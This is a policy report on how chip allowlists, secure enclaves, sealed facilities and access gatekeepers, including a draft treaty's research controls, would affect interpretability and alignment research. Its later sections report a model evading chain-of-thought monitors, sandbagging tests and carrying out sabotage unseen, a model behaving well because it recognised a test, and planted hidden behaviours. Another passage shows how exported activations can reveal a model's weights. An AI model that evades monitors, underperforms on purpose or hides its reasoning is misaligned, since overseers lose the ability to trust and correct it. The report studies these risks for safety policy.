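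This is a problem for research whose purpose is to see what happens inside a model. Suppose the four-weight network runs in a TEE, and a researcher sends it 5 and gets back 70. On an ordinary computer, she could pause the program and read the two activations, 15 and 5, but in the TEE she can read them only if the program includes an instruction to return them.

Interpretability work is still possible in a TEE, because activations are ordinary numbers in the program, which can save, change or export them without any debugging function. But somebody has to write this into the program beforehand. A report by the research institute RAND, cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, recommends running the most dangerous models only with code that experts have specified in advance, audited and signed. The audit must confirm that the code doesn't leak weights. A researcher who rewrites her program several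 times a week would need an audit each time.

Auditors could instead approve a program like NNsight once. The current version would probably fail, because Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed it to give access to a model's weights as well as its activations. The auditors would have to remove access to the weights and limit what users could save. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention interpretability as a possible use of such protected systems but leave it outside the scope of their design, so the idea of running a program like NNsight on one is this report's inference.

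Researchers could deal with the loss of breakpoints and traces by debugging on other hardware. NDIF already encourages people to develop an experiment locally on a small model and then run the same code on a large one. This works less well for bugs that appear only when a model is split across many chips.

Architecture researchers would find it harder to manage without counters. They often want to know why a new design is fast or slow, as well as whether it gives good answers, and speed can depend on how often the chip has to fetch data from memory. In a TEE they could still measure total running time, but they would lack much of the data needed to explain it.

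These restrictions could affect company researchers too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer may want to isolate a dangerous model's weights from the start of training, so that even the developer can't access them directly. A sealed room with ordinary computers would preserve the debugging tools, but the weights would be safe only if staff and visitors were trustworthy.

### What could leave?

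Researchers need to take results out of a sealed facility or a remote service in order to publish. Numbers and graphs are rarely a problem, but activations are harder to release because enough of them can reveal a model's weights.

For example, if a researcher sends the number 1 to the four-weight network, the activations are 3 and 1, which are the first two weights. If she then sets the activations to 1 and 0, the output is 4, which is the third weight. If she sets them to 0 and 1, the output is 2, which is the fourth. She now knows all four weights, although the service never let her download them.

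The same method works on a matrix inside a large model if the researcher can choose its inputs and read its outputs exactly. But a thief would need as much bandwidth to use it as to copy the weights directly. A matrix with 16,384 rows and columns has about 268 million weights, and recovering them takes 16,384 outputs of 16,384 numbers each, which is also about 268 million numbers.

This is why Bau proposes to limit how much data users can take out, so that stealing a very large model would take many months or years even with the combined bandwidth of all users. Bau expects honest researchers to need only small downloads, because they can do most of their calculations inside the service.

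For example, such a limit might apply to a service with 1,000 users and a closed model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take up 810 gigabytes. If copying the weights must take at least 180 days even when all the users work together, they can take out at most 810 / 180 = 4.5 gigabytes a day, or 4.5 megabytes per user. At that rate, one thief would need almost 500 years. Rounding the weights to a quarter of their size would cut these times to a quarter.

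Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 activations per token at each point in the residual stream, which take up about 33 kilobytes at two bytes each. The table shows how long an honest researcher would have to wait for different results.

| What she exports | Size | Time at 4.5 megabytes a day |
|---|---|---|
| A finished probe or one steering vector | 33 kilobytes | Less than a day |
| Activations at one layer for 137 tokens | 4.5 megabytes | 1 day |
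| Activations at one layer for one token in each of 10,000 texts | 328 megabytes | 73 days |
| A sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features | 8.6 gigabytes | More than 5 years |

She should therefore fit her probe inside the service and take out only the result. In speed tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NDIF similarly measured the effect of patching on its own machines and returned only that measurement. But the autoencoder would have to stay inside the service. Google could not have released the thousands of instruments in Gemma Scope 2 under such a limit. The facility could release an instrument as an exception after examining it, or let other researchers use it there.

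The limit works only against the theft of large files. A LoRA update can be small enough to export within days, and a steering vector takes up almost no space. Neither is of much use without the base model, but if that model is open, anyone with an older chip can apply the file to it. The authority would therefore need to inspect small exports for danger as well as large ones for theft. An inspector couldn't tell what a vector does by reading its numbers, and would have to add it to the model and test the model's behaviour.

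A limit on data also can't prevent someone from imitating the model. Sheshadri and colleagues used 6,000 conversations to plant a hidden behaviour in Llama 3.3. At 4 kilobytes each, these would total 24 megabytes, less than six days' allowance. But any chatbot customer can collect conversations, so this is hardly a reason to keep researchers out.

The best result for academics would be access to closed models that they can't inspect today. A company that would never give outsiders a model's weights might let them study the model in a facility that the weights couldn't leave. Outsiders could then test the explanations in studies such as Anthropic's work on Claude's internal representations. Companies could offer this access without an allowlist, and an allowlist alone would not make them do so.

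Researchers looking for a company's mistakes may also not want to work on its machines, where the company could see their ideas and early results. Bau suggests that independent organisations could run the service, with the NSF-funded one as the first. He is concerned with businesses that don't want to show their data to a competitor, but the same solution would help these researchers.

### Which experiments would each arrangement support?

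No arrangement does everything well. Unlocked chips allow every kind of experiment, but only on models that fit on them. NDIF is best for reading and changing activations, and Tinker is best for fine-tuning. A sealed facility could in principle support all of this work, but exports would be slow.

In the table, "demonstrated" means that an existing service or its software supports the work on ordinary chips. "Inferred" means that the work should be possible given how the hardware and software operate, although nobody has shown it under an allowlist.

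| Work | Unlocked chips on loan | NDIF | Tinker | Sealed facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read activations | Yes (inferred) | Yes (demonstrated) | Not through its main commands | Yes, if the program exports them (inferred) |
| Change activations during a run | Yes (inferred) | Yes (demonstrated) | Not through its main commands | Yes, but a TEE may require approved code (inferred) |
| Edit weights and keep the result | Yes (inferred) | Temporary edits (demonstrated); repeating them from a saved graph (inferred) | Only changes that come from LoRA training (demonstrated) | Yes, but the weights stay inside (inferred) |
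| Fine-tune a model | Yes, if it fits (inferred) | Small training loops (demonstrated in NNsight); long runs unlikely (inferred) | Yes, with LoRA only (demonstrated) | Yes, but the weights stay inside (inferred) |
| Train a new architecture | Yes, at small scale (inferred) | No; NNsight can study one on the researcher's own hardware (demonstrated) | No; it fine-tunes existing models | Yes, but without counters in a TEE (inferred) |

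## Who would decide which researchers get access?

Licences, loaned chips and sealed facilities all need somebody to choose who may use them. An international body, a national government, the companies that make chips, the companies that develop models, or a panel of scientists could make that choice. The table lists the likely strengths and biases of each, inferred from its position.

| Gatekeeper | Expertise | Interests | Might wrongly refuse | Might wrongly admit |
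|---|---|---|---|---|
| International body | Can hire specialists and compare risks across countries | Keeping its most powerful members in the agreement | Researchers from countries with little influence | A powerful member's state laboratory |
| National government | Background checks, intelligence, experience with licensing | Security, domestic industry, avoiding blame for an accident | Foreigners and critics of its policies | Its own military and favoured companies |
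| Chipmaker | Hardware and how people attack it, but not the science | Selling chips and obeying export rules | Small groups that cost more to check than they spend | Large customers |
| Model developer | Its own models, which it knows better than anyone | Reputation, trade secrets, sales | Critics, rivals and people without contacts at the company | Friendly researchers and business partners |
| Panel of scientists | Whether an experiment would answer its question | Progress in the field, and the panellists' own careers | Competitors and people with unorthodox ideas | Respected colleagues with poor security |

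Any of these gatekeepers will refuse some honest applicants and license some dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people apply for licences and ten of them intend harm. If the screening catches nine of the ten but also refuses 5% of the honest applicants, about 500 honest people are turned away and one dangerous person still gets a licence. When dangerous applicants are this rare, even fairly accurate screening refuses mostly harmless people.

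Gatekeepers would face different consequences for approving a dangerous applicant than for refusing legitimate researchers. A government agency would probably be too strict, because it would face an inquiry if it licensed someone dangerous, but few people would ever hear about the researchers it refused. A chipmaker would probably be too lenient with people who buy a lot of chips, because it loses a sale when it refuses a customer.

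A government could also misuse what it learns. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) warns that hardware built to monitor AI development could be used to spy on people using it for legitimate purposes.

Chipmakers would have some power even if somebody else decided which researchers get access, because they build the keys into the chips. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a chip could also stop working unless it received a firmware update about every three months, so whoever signs the updates could halt a project by withholding one. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find an institution that all major powers trust, and they propose the device itself as a substitute. But people would still have to write the rules the device applies. The device can count the FLOP in a training run, but people would have to judge whether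 an experiment that restores a model's knowledge of dangerous biology is worth the risk.

### The research controls in MIRI's draft treaty

An international gatekeeper might look like the office proposed in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would decide what AI research is permitted. The treaty's only whitelist, however, covers training techniques, not models.

The treaty restricts research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make compliance harder to verify. This covers large improvements in training general-purpose models, methods for training a model across many scattered sites, better AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted.

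A Research Controls division, with a representative from every member country, would classify all restricted research as either Controlled or Banned. Countries would have to monitor Controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prohibit Banned research, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it.

Researchers can ask the division where the boundaries lie or ask it to move them, but the treaty sets no deadline for an answer and does not require the division to give reasons. The procedure for disputes is much faster, but only countries can use it. A country that receives a complaint from another must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

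The division is part of a technical body under an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The council can make new decisions only by consensus, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions. So even if a researcher persuaded the division to relax a boundary, either government could block the change.

The veto can also help her. Emergency changes to the boundaries, like those to the computation limits, lapse after 30 days without the council's approval, so an emergency ban can last beyond that only if both governments consent. The procedure for ordinary changes is less clear. The treaty's article on research refers to a procedure in the article on the council, but that article, perhaps by oversight, doesn't list research among the subjects the procedure covers.

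Scher and colleagues justify the small council by saying that these two countries lead in AI and that a treaty is easier to adapt when few parties have to agree. They expect that other powerful states may join, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the council might never have other members.

### What the draft leaves open for interpretability

Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until the dangers have passed. One possible condition for lifting them is that researchers have a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Interpretability could contribute to this, but the article on research doesn't mention it.

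Most interpretability work appears to be allowed. Recording a model's activations doesn't improve its training, and training runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. The treaty defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's weights, which would include training a sparse autoencoder but probably not silencing an attention head by hand. The technical body may also authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the normal limits.

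Decisions are harder to predict when a discovery has two uses. Suppose a researcher trying to explain how a model works finds that developers could leave out most of its parts, cutting the cost of training by nine-tenths. Her result would be a restricted subject because it would dramatically reduce the computation needed to develop a model. Similarly, a model organism that hides its abilities during tests helps auditors improve those tests, but it might also show a government how to deceive inspectors, so the division could decide that it undermines verification.

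The researcher can't be sure of the classification in either case before she has a result. The treaty requires each country to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries of restricted methods, but it doesn't specify whether she could still publish the rest of her study.

Researchers in neighbouring fields could face scrutiny even if their own work is unrestricted. American and Chinese officials might interview them, monitor their employment, or place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. A university group that trains model organisms could plausibly be one of these organisations.

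### How the earlier version differed

An earlier version of the treaty accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. That version restricted more research but gave more countries a say.

Article VIII of that version covered any change to the methods behind frontier models that made AI even slightly more capable or efficient. An interpretability result that let developers train models 5% faster would have counted. The article also covered all approaches to AI other than machine learning, and it had no exemption for specific applications.

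*Article III* would have filled the council's 15 seats with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. The council would have made most decisions by majority vote. All member countries would have met at least once a year to set overall policy, with one vote each. Brazil, for example, could have stood for election to the council. Under the later draft, it would send a representative to the Research Controls division but could join the council's discussions only by invitation.

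The earlier Article III also invited countries to give extra money for safety research and named interpretability as one of the subjects. The later article on the council omits this. The earlier Article IV let countries appeal against excessive delays in the review of a training run, but the later draft has no such appeal. Under the earlier Article IX, the auditors would have come from the international agency instead of from the United States and China, though officials could also have monitored researchers' whereabouts.

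An interpretability researcher would probably prefer the later draft for what it lets her study, but the earlier draft would have given her government more ways to object if the authority refused her access.

### Developers as gatekeepers

AI companies already choose which outside researchers to support. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that were open to academics or expected to reopen in September 2026. Six belonged to AI companies, three to universities or university groups, and one to a public agency. Anthropic, for example, had announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups.

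Most of the companies' awards are credits or seats for using their models. These save researchers money but do not let them see a closed model's activations, so they are a poor substitute for the access that interpretability researchers need.

The programmes were clearer about who could apply than about what happened afterwards. Nine stated conditions for eligibility, and five accepted only certain types of institution. Six didn't specify how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of use or results. An AI model helped classify the documents in two separate passes, which produced the same figures here but often differed on matters of interpretation, such as who was liable for misuse.

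Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements but found only three. She met a more serious obstacle at a university where she had won a 25-seat workspace for her research team. University policy required her to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She reports that she sent a request limited to public and other unrestricted data and received an automatic ticket. Eighteen days later, she still had no substantive answer.

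This is one case, told by the person affected, and the university may have been working on an answer. But it shows that an applicant can need approval from the company and then from the university. The company could count the workspace as awarded and the university could count the request as received, while the team still could not start the planned work. A research licence for a controlled chip could be held up in the same way.

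In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent tests for most sensitive flaws. They also reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. According to informal discussions among researchers, some applicants to official access programmes never received an answer, and there was a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. The terms may have changed since 2024.

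Fear of losing an account can also affect what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues describe an incentive to choose harmless tests over offensive or dangerous ones, even if the dangerous ones matter more. A researcher whose whole laboratory depended on one licence would have the same incentive.

They propose that companies offer researchers a safe harbour with two parts:

- A legal safe harbour would protect people from lawsuits if they test a product in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws.
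- A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. The company could let trusted universities or non-profit organisations decide which researchers get protected accounts, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

A promise not to sue would do little to help a researcher whose chip won't run her model. Letting universities authorise researchers would be more useful, because chips could accept a university's signature as they would under an institutional licence. The security objection is that one careless university could then weaken the whole system. The authority could address this by auditing a sample of each university's decisions and withdrawing the right to sign from any university that repeatedly admitted people without proper checks.

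### When the applicant wants to test the gatekeeper

Independent evaluators work under similar constraints. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), AI companies typically give them limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. The paper argues that wider access would help evaluators avoid wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe. It acknowledges that supporting evaluators takes up company staff time and that evaluators could leak trade secrets, although it describes leaks as unlikely.

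Suppose a developer announces that its model has unlearned how to make a biological weapon, and a researcher applies for access to test whether the knowledge returns after fine-tuning. The developer may refuse because the test is dangerous or because it expects the model to fail, and the researcher has no way to find out which.

Gatekeepers other than the developer would also have conflicts of interest. If an authority approved the models on the allowlist, a researcher who suspected that one of them had a hidden flaw would also be questioning the authority's judgement. A chipmaker would have to decide whether to help someone look for ways around the restrictions built into its own chips. Even a panel of scientists might have to judge a proposal to refute a panellist's best-known paper.

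The draft treaty has this problem too. Its technical body would test new models to see whether the limits on training should change. According to MIRI, the body would keep the details secret unless its head thought releasing them was necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. Outsiders would therefore struggle to prove that a limit was too strict or too loose.

The obvious remedy is to bar people from ruling on applications to test their own claims. Another body would decide, and the developer or authority could submit evidence about the dangers but not vote. A security official could object that outsiders know less about the model and might approve a test the developer would rightly have stopped. The deciding body should therefore hear the developer's evidence and require the riskiest tests to run in a sealed facility. But the objection is a weak reason to let the developer decide,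 since the purpose of the test is to find out whether the developer is right.

### How astronomers share a telescope

Scientists have long allocated expensive equipment among themselves. For example, the Space Telescope Science Institute in Baltimore holds a competition each year for observing time on the James Webb Space Telescope. For the round that began in mid-2025, astronomers submitted about 2,400 proposals and asked for about nine times as many hours as were available.

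Panels of astronomers judge how much a proposal would contribute to its own field, how much it matters to astronomy as a whole, and whether it needs this telescope. They don't see the applicants' names until they have ranked the proposals. They then check that the leading teams are qualified, and the institute's director makes the final decision. Successful teams usually have the data to themselves for up to a year, after which anybody can download it and check their conclusions.

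The institute first hid applicants' names in 2018, for proposals to use the older Hubble telescope. In previous rounds, men's proposals had consistently succeeded slightly more often than women's. In the first anonymous round, women's did slightly better. One round is weak evidence, but anonymity should also help newcomers, whose names wouldn't help them with a panel.

This system would suit a sealed facility or a shared cluster, where one project's GPU hours are unavailable to everyone else. It would suit licences badly, because two students can both hold one without getting in each other's way, so there is no need to rank them. A panel that accepted only the best ninth of licence applications would refuse the rest for reasons unrelated to safety. A licensing panel should ask only whether a project is competent and whether its value justifies its risk.

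Astronomers also don't have to worry that a colleague will use their research to hurt someone. A panel can tell whether a relearning test makes sense, but it can't verify the applicant's identity, especially if her name is hidden. The work could be divided so that the panel judges the anonymous plans, a government office checks the people behind the successful ones, and the chipmaker only makes sure that the chips recognise the resulting licences.

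### Which safeguards would help?

Applicants first need to know the rules. Publishing them is clearly practicable, since most of the programmes in Lavinda's study published their eligibility conditions. A criterion like "appropriate" would leave the authority free to decide each case as it likes. The authority could publish what it requires of a project but keep its methods for detecting fraud secret, because a security official might object that published criteria tell dangerous people what to write.

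Time limits would have helped Lavinda, but only if they also applied to her university. A hurried reviewer might approve a harmful project, however. If a reviewer misses the deadline, low-risk applications could therefore be approved automatically, while others go to another reviewer.

The authority should give reasons to every applicant it refuses. Without them, the applicant can't correct a misunderstanding, and nobody can tell whether the authority favours its friends. But detailed reasons could show a malicious applicant how to write a more convincing application, or reveal what an intelligence agency knows. In such cases the authority could give the applicant a summary and send the full explanation to an appeal body.

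The appeal body would have to be independent of whoever made the first decision. In the earlier example, screening wrongly refused about 500 honest people. Suppose an appeal body restores 400 of them but also mistakenly admits one of the nine dangerous applicants. The number of dangerous licence holders rises from one to two, which is the security objection. Admitting 400 more researchers is easily worth that risk if the licences cover models that have memorised facts about fictitious authors, but it may not be if they cover models that can help with biological weapons. Appeals could therefore be generous for low-risk projects and much stricter for the few that could cause a catastrophe.

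Newcomers need reserved places wherever capacity is limited, because established groups write better applications and know more of the reviewers. The mouse study also suggests that newcomers account for much of what science gains from open access. But a person with no record is hard to check, and a spy or terrorist may look much like a new student. The authority could start newcomers on less dangerous models or inside a sealed facility, and widen their access once they had completed a project.

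Finally, the gatekeeper should be able to block publication only on security grounds that it states in writing and that the appeal body can review. Otherwise a developer could give its critics access and then suppress their findings. Security officials have a strong objection, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous method once it is public, and a written explanation may hint at what the method does. But few dangerous studies need to stay entirely secret. If a researcher shows that a model trained to forget how to make a weapon can relearn it, the authority could withhold the weights and the training data and still let her report that the safeguard failed.

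## Do the benefits of an allowlist outweigh the loss to research?

Even with generous exemptions and fair gatekeepers, an allowlist would prevent some useful research. Its supporters can accept this and argue that the loss is worth bearing. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Someone could modify a powerful model and use it to cause severe harm.
2. Weaker controls would not stop this.
3. People would abuse exceptions for research.
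4. Researchers can catch up after a delay, but nobody can undo a catastrophe.

### The case for accepting the loss

Tse and colleagues explain how a single modified model could do widespread damage. Removing the safeguards from the largest open models takes skill and many chips, but if one group does it and publishes the result, people without that skill can download the modified model. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing the safeguards releases more dangerous ability in larger models than in smaller ones.

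Open models may later be able to do what closed models can do today. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

Critics can answer that this danger is still in the future. A modified open model adds little risk if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, and Barnett thinks governments need not regulate inference until a catastrophically dangerous model exists. Supporters would reply that waiting that long would be too late, because manufacturers need years to build the mechanism and replace older chips. This lead time is a good reason to prepare the hardware early, but not to switch the allowlist on. Chips could carry an inactive check, and researchers would lose nothing until a government activated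 it.

The evidence that weaker controls fail is quite strong. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Limits on large training runs don't cover such small changes, and a developer that releases a model in stages still loses control of it once the weights are public.

An allowlist would be weak while older chips still worked, and it might never constrain a hostile state. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, reports that experts disagree about whether hardware could verify what rival states do with AI. Their views range from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

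Several imperfect measures might together protect people about as well as an allowlist would. For biological weapons, developers could filter the training data, and companies that make DNA to order could check what customers ask for. Supporters of an allowlist can fairly reply that such measures don't work for every danger. DNA checks do nothing about hacking, and a developer would struggle to filter out everything useful to a hacker and still produce a model that programs well. An allowlist may therefore add more protection against cyberattacks than against biological weapons.

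Research exceptions create a real danger, since a spy could obtain a licence or a careless laboratory could leak a model. How much a leak matters depends on how many uncontrolled chips remain. While these chips are common, a criminal can modify an open model on one without a licence. Once they are rare, a leaked model won't run on the chips most people have.

A licence holder who misuses the licensed machines themselves is a harder problem. She might need only one answer from a dangerous model, and she could memorise it and leave. This justifies strict rules, perhaps including supervision in a sealed facility, for models that could give such an answer, but not for harmless models.

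The claim that research can wait is the weakest part of the case for an allowlist, because some of the delayed research would itself make a catastrophe less likely. Geneticists did return to Celera's genes once they were free to use. Scher and colleagues also argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and a few years' delay seems minor next to that.

For example, suppose that over ten years there is a 2% chance that a modified model causes a catastrophe and a 5% chance that an approved model causes one through an undiscovered flaw. An allowlist might halve the first risk to 1%. If the loss of research raised the second to 6%, the total would still be about 7%, the same as without the allowlist. If it raised the second only to 5.5%, the total would fall to about 6.5%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured either effect.

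An authority could reduce the harm by giving priority to safety research. OpenAI did something similar when it paused many computing jobs involving Astra until it could move them to more secure systems, and prioritized safety and alignment work. But OpenAI was choosing among its own projects, and an authority would find it harder to predict which outside group was about to discover a flaw.

### Can an authority tell which models are safe?

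Critics of an allowlist can also argue that it would undermine itself. The authority has to judge whether a model is safe before approving it, and researchers learn how to make that judgement partly through experiments that the chips would block.

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, even developers struggle to directly verify many properties of their most advanced models. It calls interpretability techniques "currently inadequate to reliably verify the inner workings" of such systems to other parties. Outsiders could verify some simpler facts now or soon, such as how much computing power a developer used, where its training data came from, and whether it followed a testing procedure.

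An authority could base its list on those facts. It would know that every approved model had passed the current tests, but not whether the tests had missed something. Tse and colleagues warn that ordinary tests, which only examine a model's answers, measure the minimum harm it could do. To estimate the maximum harm, testers have to fine-tune the model, steer it, remove some of its weights or merge it with another model.

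If the allowlist worked perfectly, the authority could worry less about what criminals might do to an approved model, but it would still need to know whether the unmodified model had hidden abilities. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, an essay by the researcher Neel Nanda, lists possible ways to look for such behaviour, including training the model to be more forthcoming and training false beliefs into it to trick it. Both methods create weights that are not on the allowlist.

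The authority could run these tests in its own laboratory, on unrestricted machines. This would probably be enough to apply known methods, but outsiders might find faults in those methods sooner, as Dorna and colleagues did with several measures of unlearning. An authority that had already used those measures to approve models would have less reason to look for faults in them.

Supporters can also reply that the authority needn't decide whether a model is safe. It could instead confirm that the model is the unmodified version its developer released, as in the certificate scheme. This avoids the problem, but the list then protects people only against tampering. If the developer had missed a dangerous flaw, every controlled chip would run the flawed model but not a version that an outsider had repaired.

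### What would have to happen before the restrictions ended?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a related problem. Besides a strong alignment field with several years of success, they suggest these conditions for lifting its restrictions:

- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls limit the misuse and spread of AI.
- A globally monitored project is developing AI with due caution.

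MIRI says the treaty would give the world time for "urgently needed research" into the safe design of superhuman minds. The treaty would therefore restrict AI research while depending on the success of some AI research before the restrictions could end.

The treaty leaves considerable room for alignment research in small training runs. But a new alignment method is often a new way of training a model, so researchers might have to persuade officials to whitelist it before they could test it on a model large enough to provide good evidence.

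Researchers couldn't test alignment methods on models above 10²⁴ FLOP without a special exception. Yet Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems, so years of success with weaker models wouldn't show whether the methods worked on stronger ones. Scher and colleagues could answer that researchers in the monitored project would find out gradually and carefully. This is reasonable, but governments would have to start the project before they had the evidence they most wanted.

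An allowlist would make it harder to gather evidence even on weaker models. The table shows which kinds researchers could gather without a licence or exemption.

| Evidence that alignment research is succeeding | Weight check | Weight-and-code check |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical argument that a method should work | Possible | Possible |
| Predicting an approved model's misbehaviour from its activations | Possible | Only with an approved research program |
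| Preventing the misbehaviour by steering | Possible | Only with an approved research program |
| Removing it by training and checking later whether it returns | Not possible | Not possible |
| Finding flaws that other researchers planted in a model | Not possible, unless the flawed model is on the list | Not possible, unless the flawed model and a suitable program are approved |
| Showing that a training method produces well-behaved models of several designs | Not possible | Not possible |

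With a weight check, researchers could build a record of finding problems and suppressing them temporarily, but not of fixing them permanently. A government would most want to see permanent fixes before it allowed anyone to build something more powerful. If the treaty's sponsors added an allowlist, they would need to exempt research on permanent fixes or accept that their own conditions might take much longer to meet.

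The treaty may also end before researchers are ready. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a secret project could defeat it, and that leaders might then consider building superintelligence themselves. A country can withdraw with 12 months' notice. If the treaty collapsed after ten years, the world would have to rely on whatever alignment research people had completed by then, so slowing that research would do the most harm in this situation.

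### How much does interpretability contribute to safety?

The harm from restricting interpretability research depends on how useful that research is. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is hopeful about its usefulness in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). There are a huge number of jailbreaks, or ways to trick a model into revealing dangerous information, and developers discover each one only by trying it. Amodei argues that if developers could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. An authority would very much want this information before approving a model.

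Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), written in a personal capacity, he says he does not expect current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, to produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems.

Nanda argues that interpretability tools make mistakes, and that researchers usually have no known correct answer to compare the results with. It is also hard to prove that a model is not deceptive, because a tool that finds nothing may have missed something. But a sufficiently intelligent system could also get around tests of its behaviour, so he recommends using both interpretability and behavioural tests.

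One commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince other people that the model was deceptive. If so, an authority would have trouble using that evidence to defend its decision to a developer that disagreed.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explains that his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and was choosing work it could test on practical tasks. He cites Anthropic's research on whether Claude recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. He also told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". His interviewer, Wiblin, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead. Even so, in a passage quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to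 read AI minds*, Nanda said people should not massively reduce their investment in it.

Nanda's scepticism about interpretability is a poor argument for accepting the loss to research. If he is right about probes and steering, a weight check would do less damage than it first appears, because it permits both. But if no single method is reliable, an authority needs many methods, including those that involve further training.

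Results from 2026 support parts of both views. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay from 2023, claimed that almost anything people want to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. AuditBench gives this claim some support, since looking inside a model usually helped less than well-chosen prompts. The blackmail experiment by Gurnee and colleagues is a good counterexample, as it showed that Claude behaved well partly because it recognised a test.

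The prompts-and-answers approach has since run into problems too. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it also carried out sabotage without alerting the monitors.

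OpenAI obtained these results largely by telling Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what the model can do rather than what it normally does. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and judged it better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But if the flags came partly from reading Astra's reasoning, some of the improvement could reflect better concealment.

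OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. That need makes interpretability more valuable than it was in 2025, when Amodei and Nanda wrote their essays, but it doesn't make the existing tools more reliable.

Astra's design may add to the problem in later models. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that passes its activations through some of its layers repeatedly. Such a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard for keeping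 reasoning readable.

An allowlist could help enforce such a standard, because the authority could refuse models whose reasoning nobody can follow. But outside researchers can't inspect Astra's activations. Their best substitute may be to train and study small looped models, and the same allowlist would prevent that.

### Does interpretability also speed up AI progress?

Some supporters of an allowlist might see less interpretability research as a benefit. Understanding how a model works may help developers make the next one cheaper or more powerful. The token-saving method in *Defragmenting Language Models* is a small example.

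Interpretability could also lead people to use AI more widely. Amodei notes that companies avoid using AI in high-stakes financial work and other settings where a few mistakes could be very harmful, because they can't fully limit what the models do. Better explanations of the models' behavior could remove this obstacle. Wider use would be good if the explanations were correct, but dangerous if they only made people feel safe.

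Nobody appears to have measured how much interpretability contributes to AI progress, but it probably contributes much less than research that sets out to improve models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, and its inventors were working on machine translation. A single useful discovery could make interpretability's contribution large, though, so the lack of large effects so far is not strong evidence that there will never be one.

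Even if interpretability research did a lot to improve models, an allowlist would be a clumsy way to prevent that. Companies permitted to develop new models could keep using interpretability to improve them. A weight check would also let academics keep studying activations, where they might find ideas that make models more efficient, but it would block research on whether unlearning lasts. The draft treaty's limits on efficiency research address the problem more directly.

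### How would milder controls affect research?

Governments have other ways to control dangerous models, and most of them would leave academics freer than an allowlist would. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one in which developers notify a government before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power check the notification before providing that power. At first this would apply only to large training runs, so it would hardly affect a university group that modifies existing models.

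Restricting the release of weights would have a greater effect. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), part of a report by the US government agency NTIA, warns that this could slow research on safety and interpretability and drive researchers to other countries. It adds that narrow restrictions on particular kinds of model may do less harm. The agency also considers having the government monitor open models and act only when it finds an unacceptable risk. Researchers could then carry on as usual until the government intervened.

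A developer can also release a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then gave more people access, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Other researchers had to wait, but could then change the model however they liked.

The table compares only the effects on academic research, not how well each measure would prevent harm.

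| Control | Studying the strongest models | Modifying models researchers already have | Training small new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting large training runs | No direct effect | No effect | No effect |
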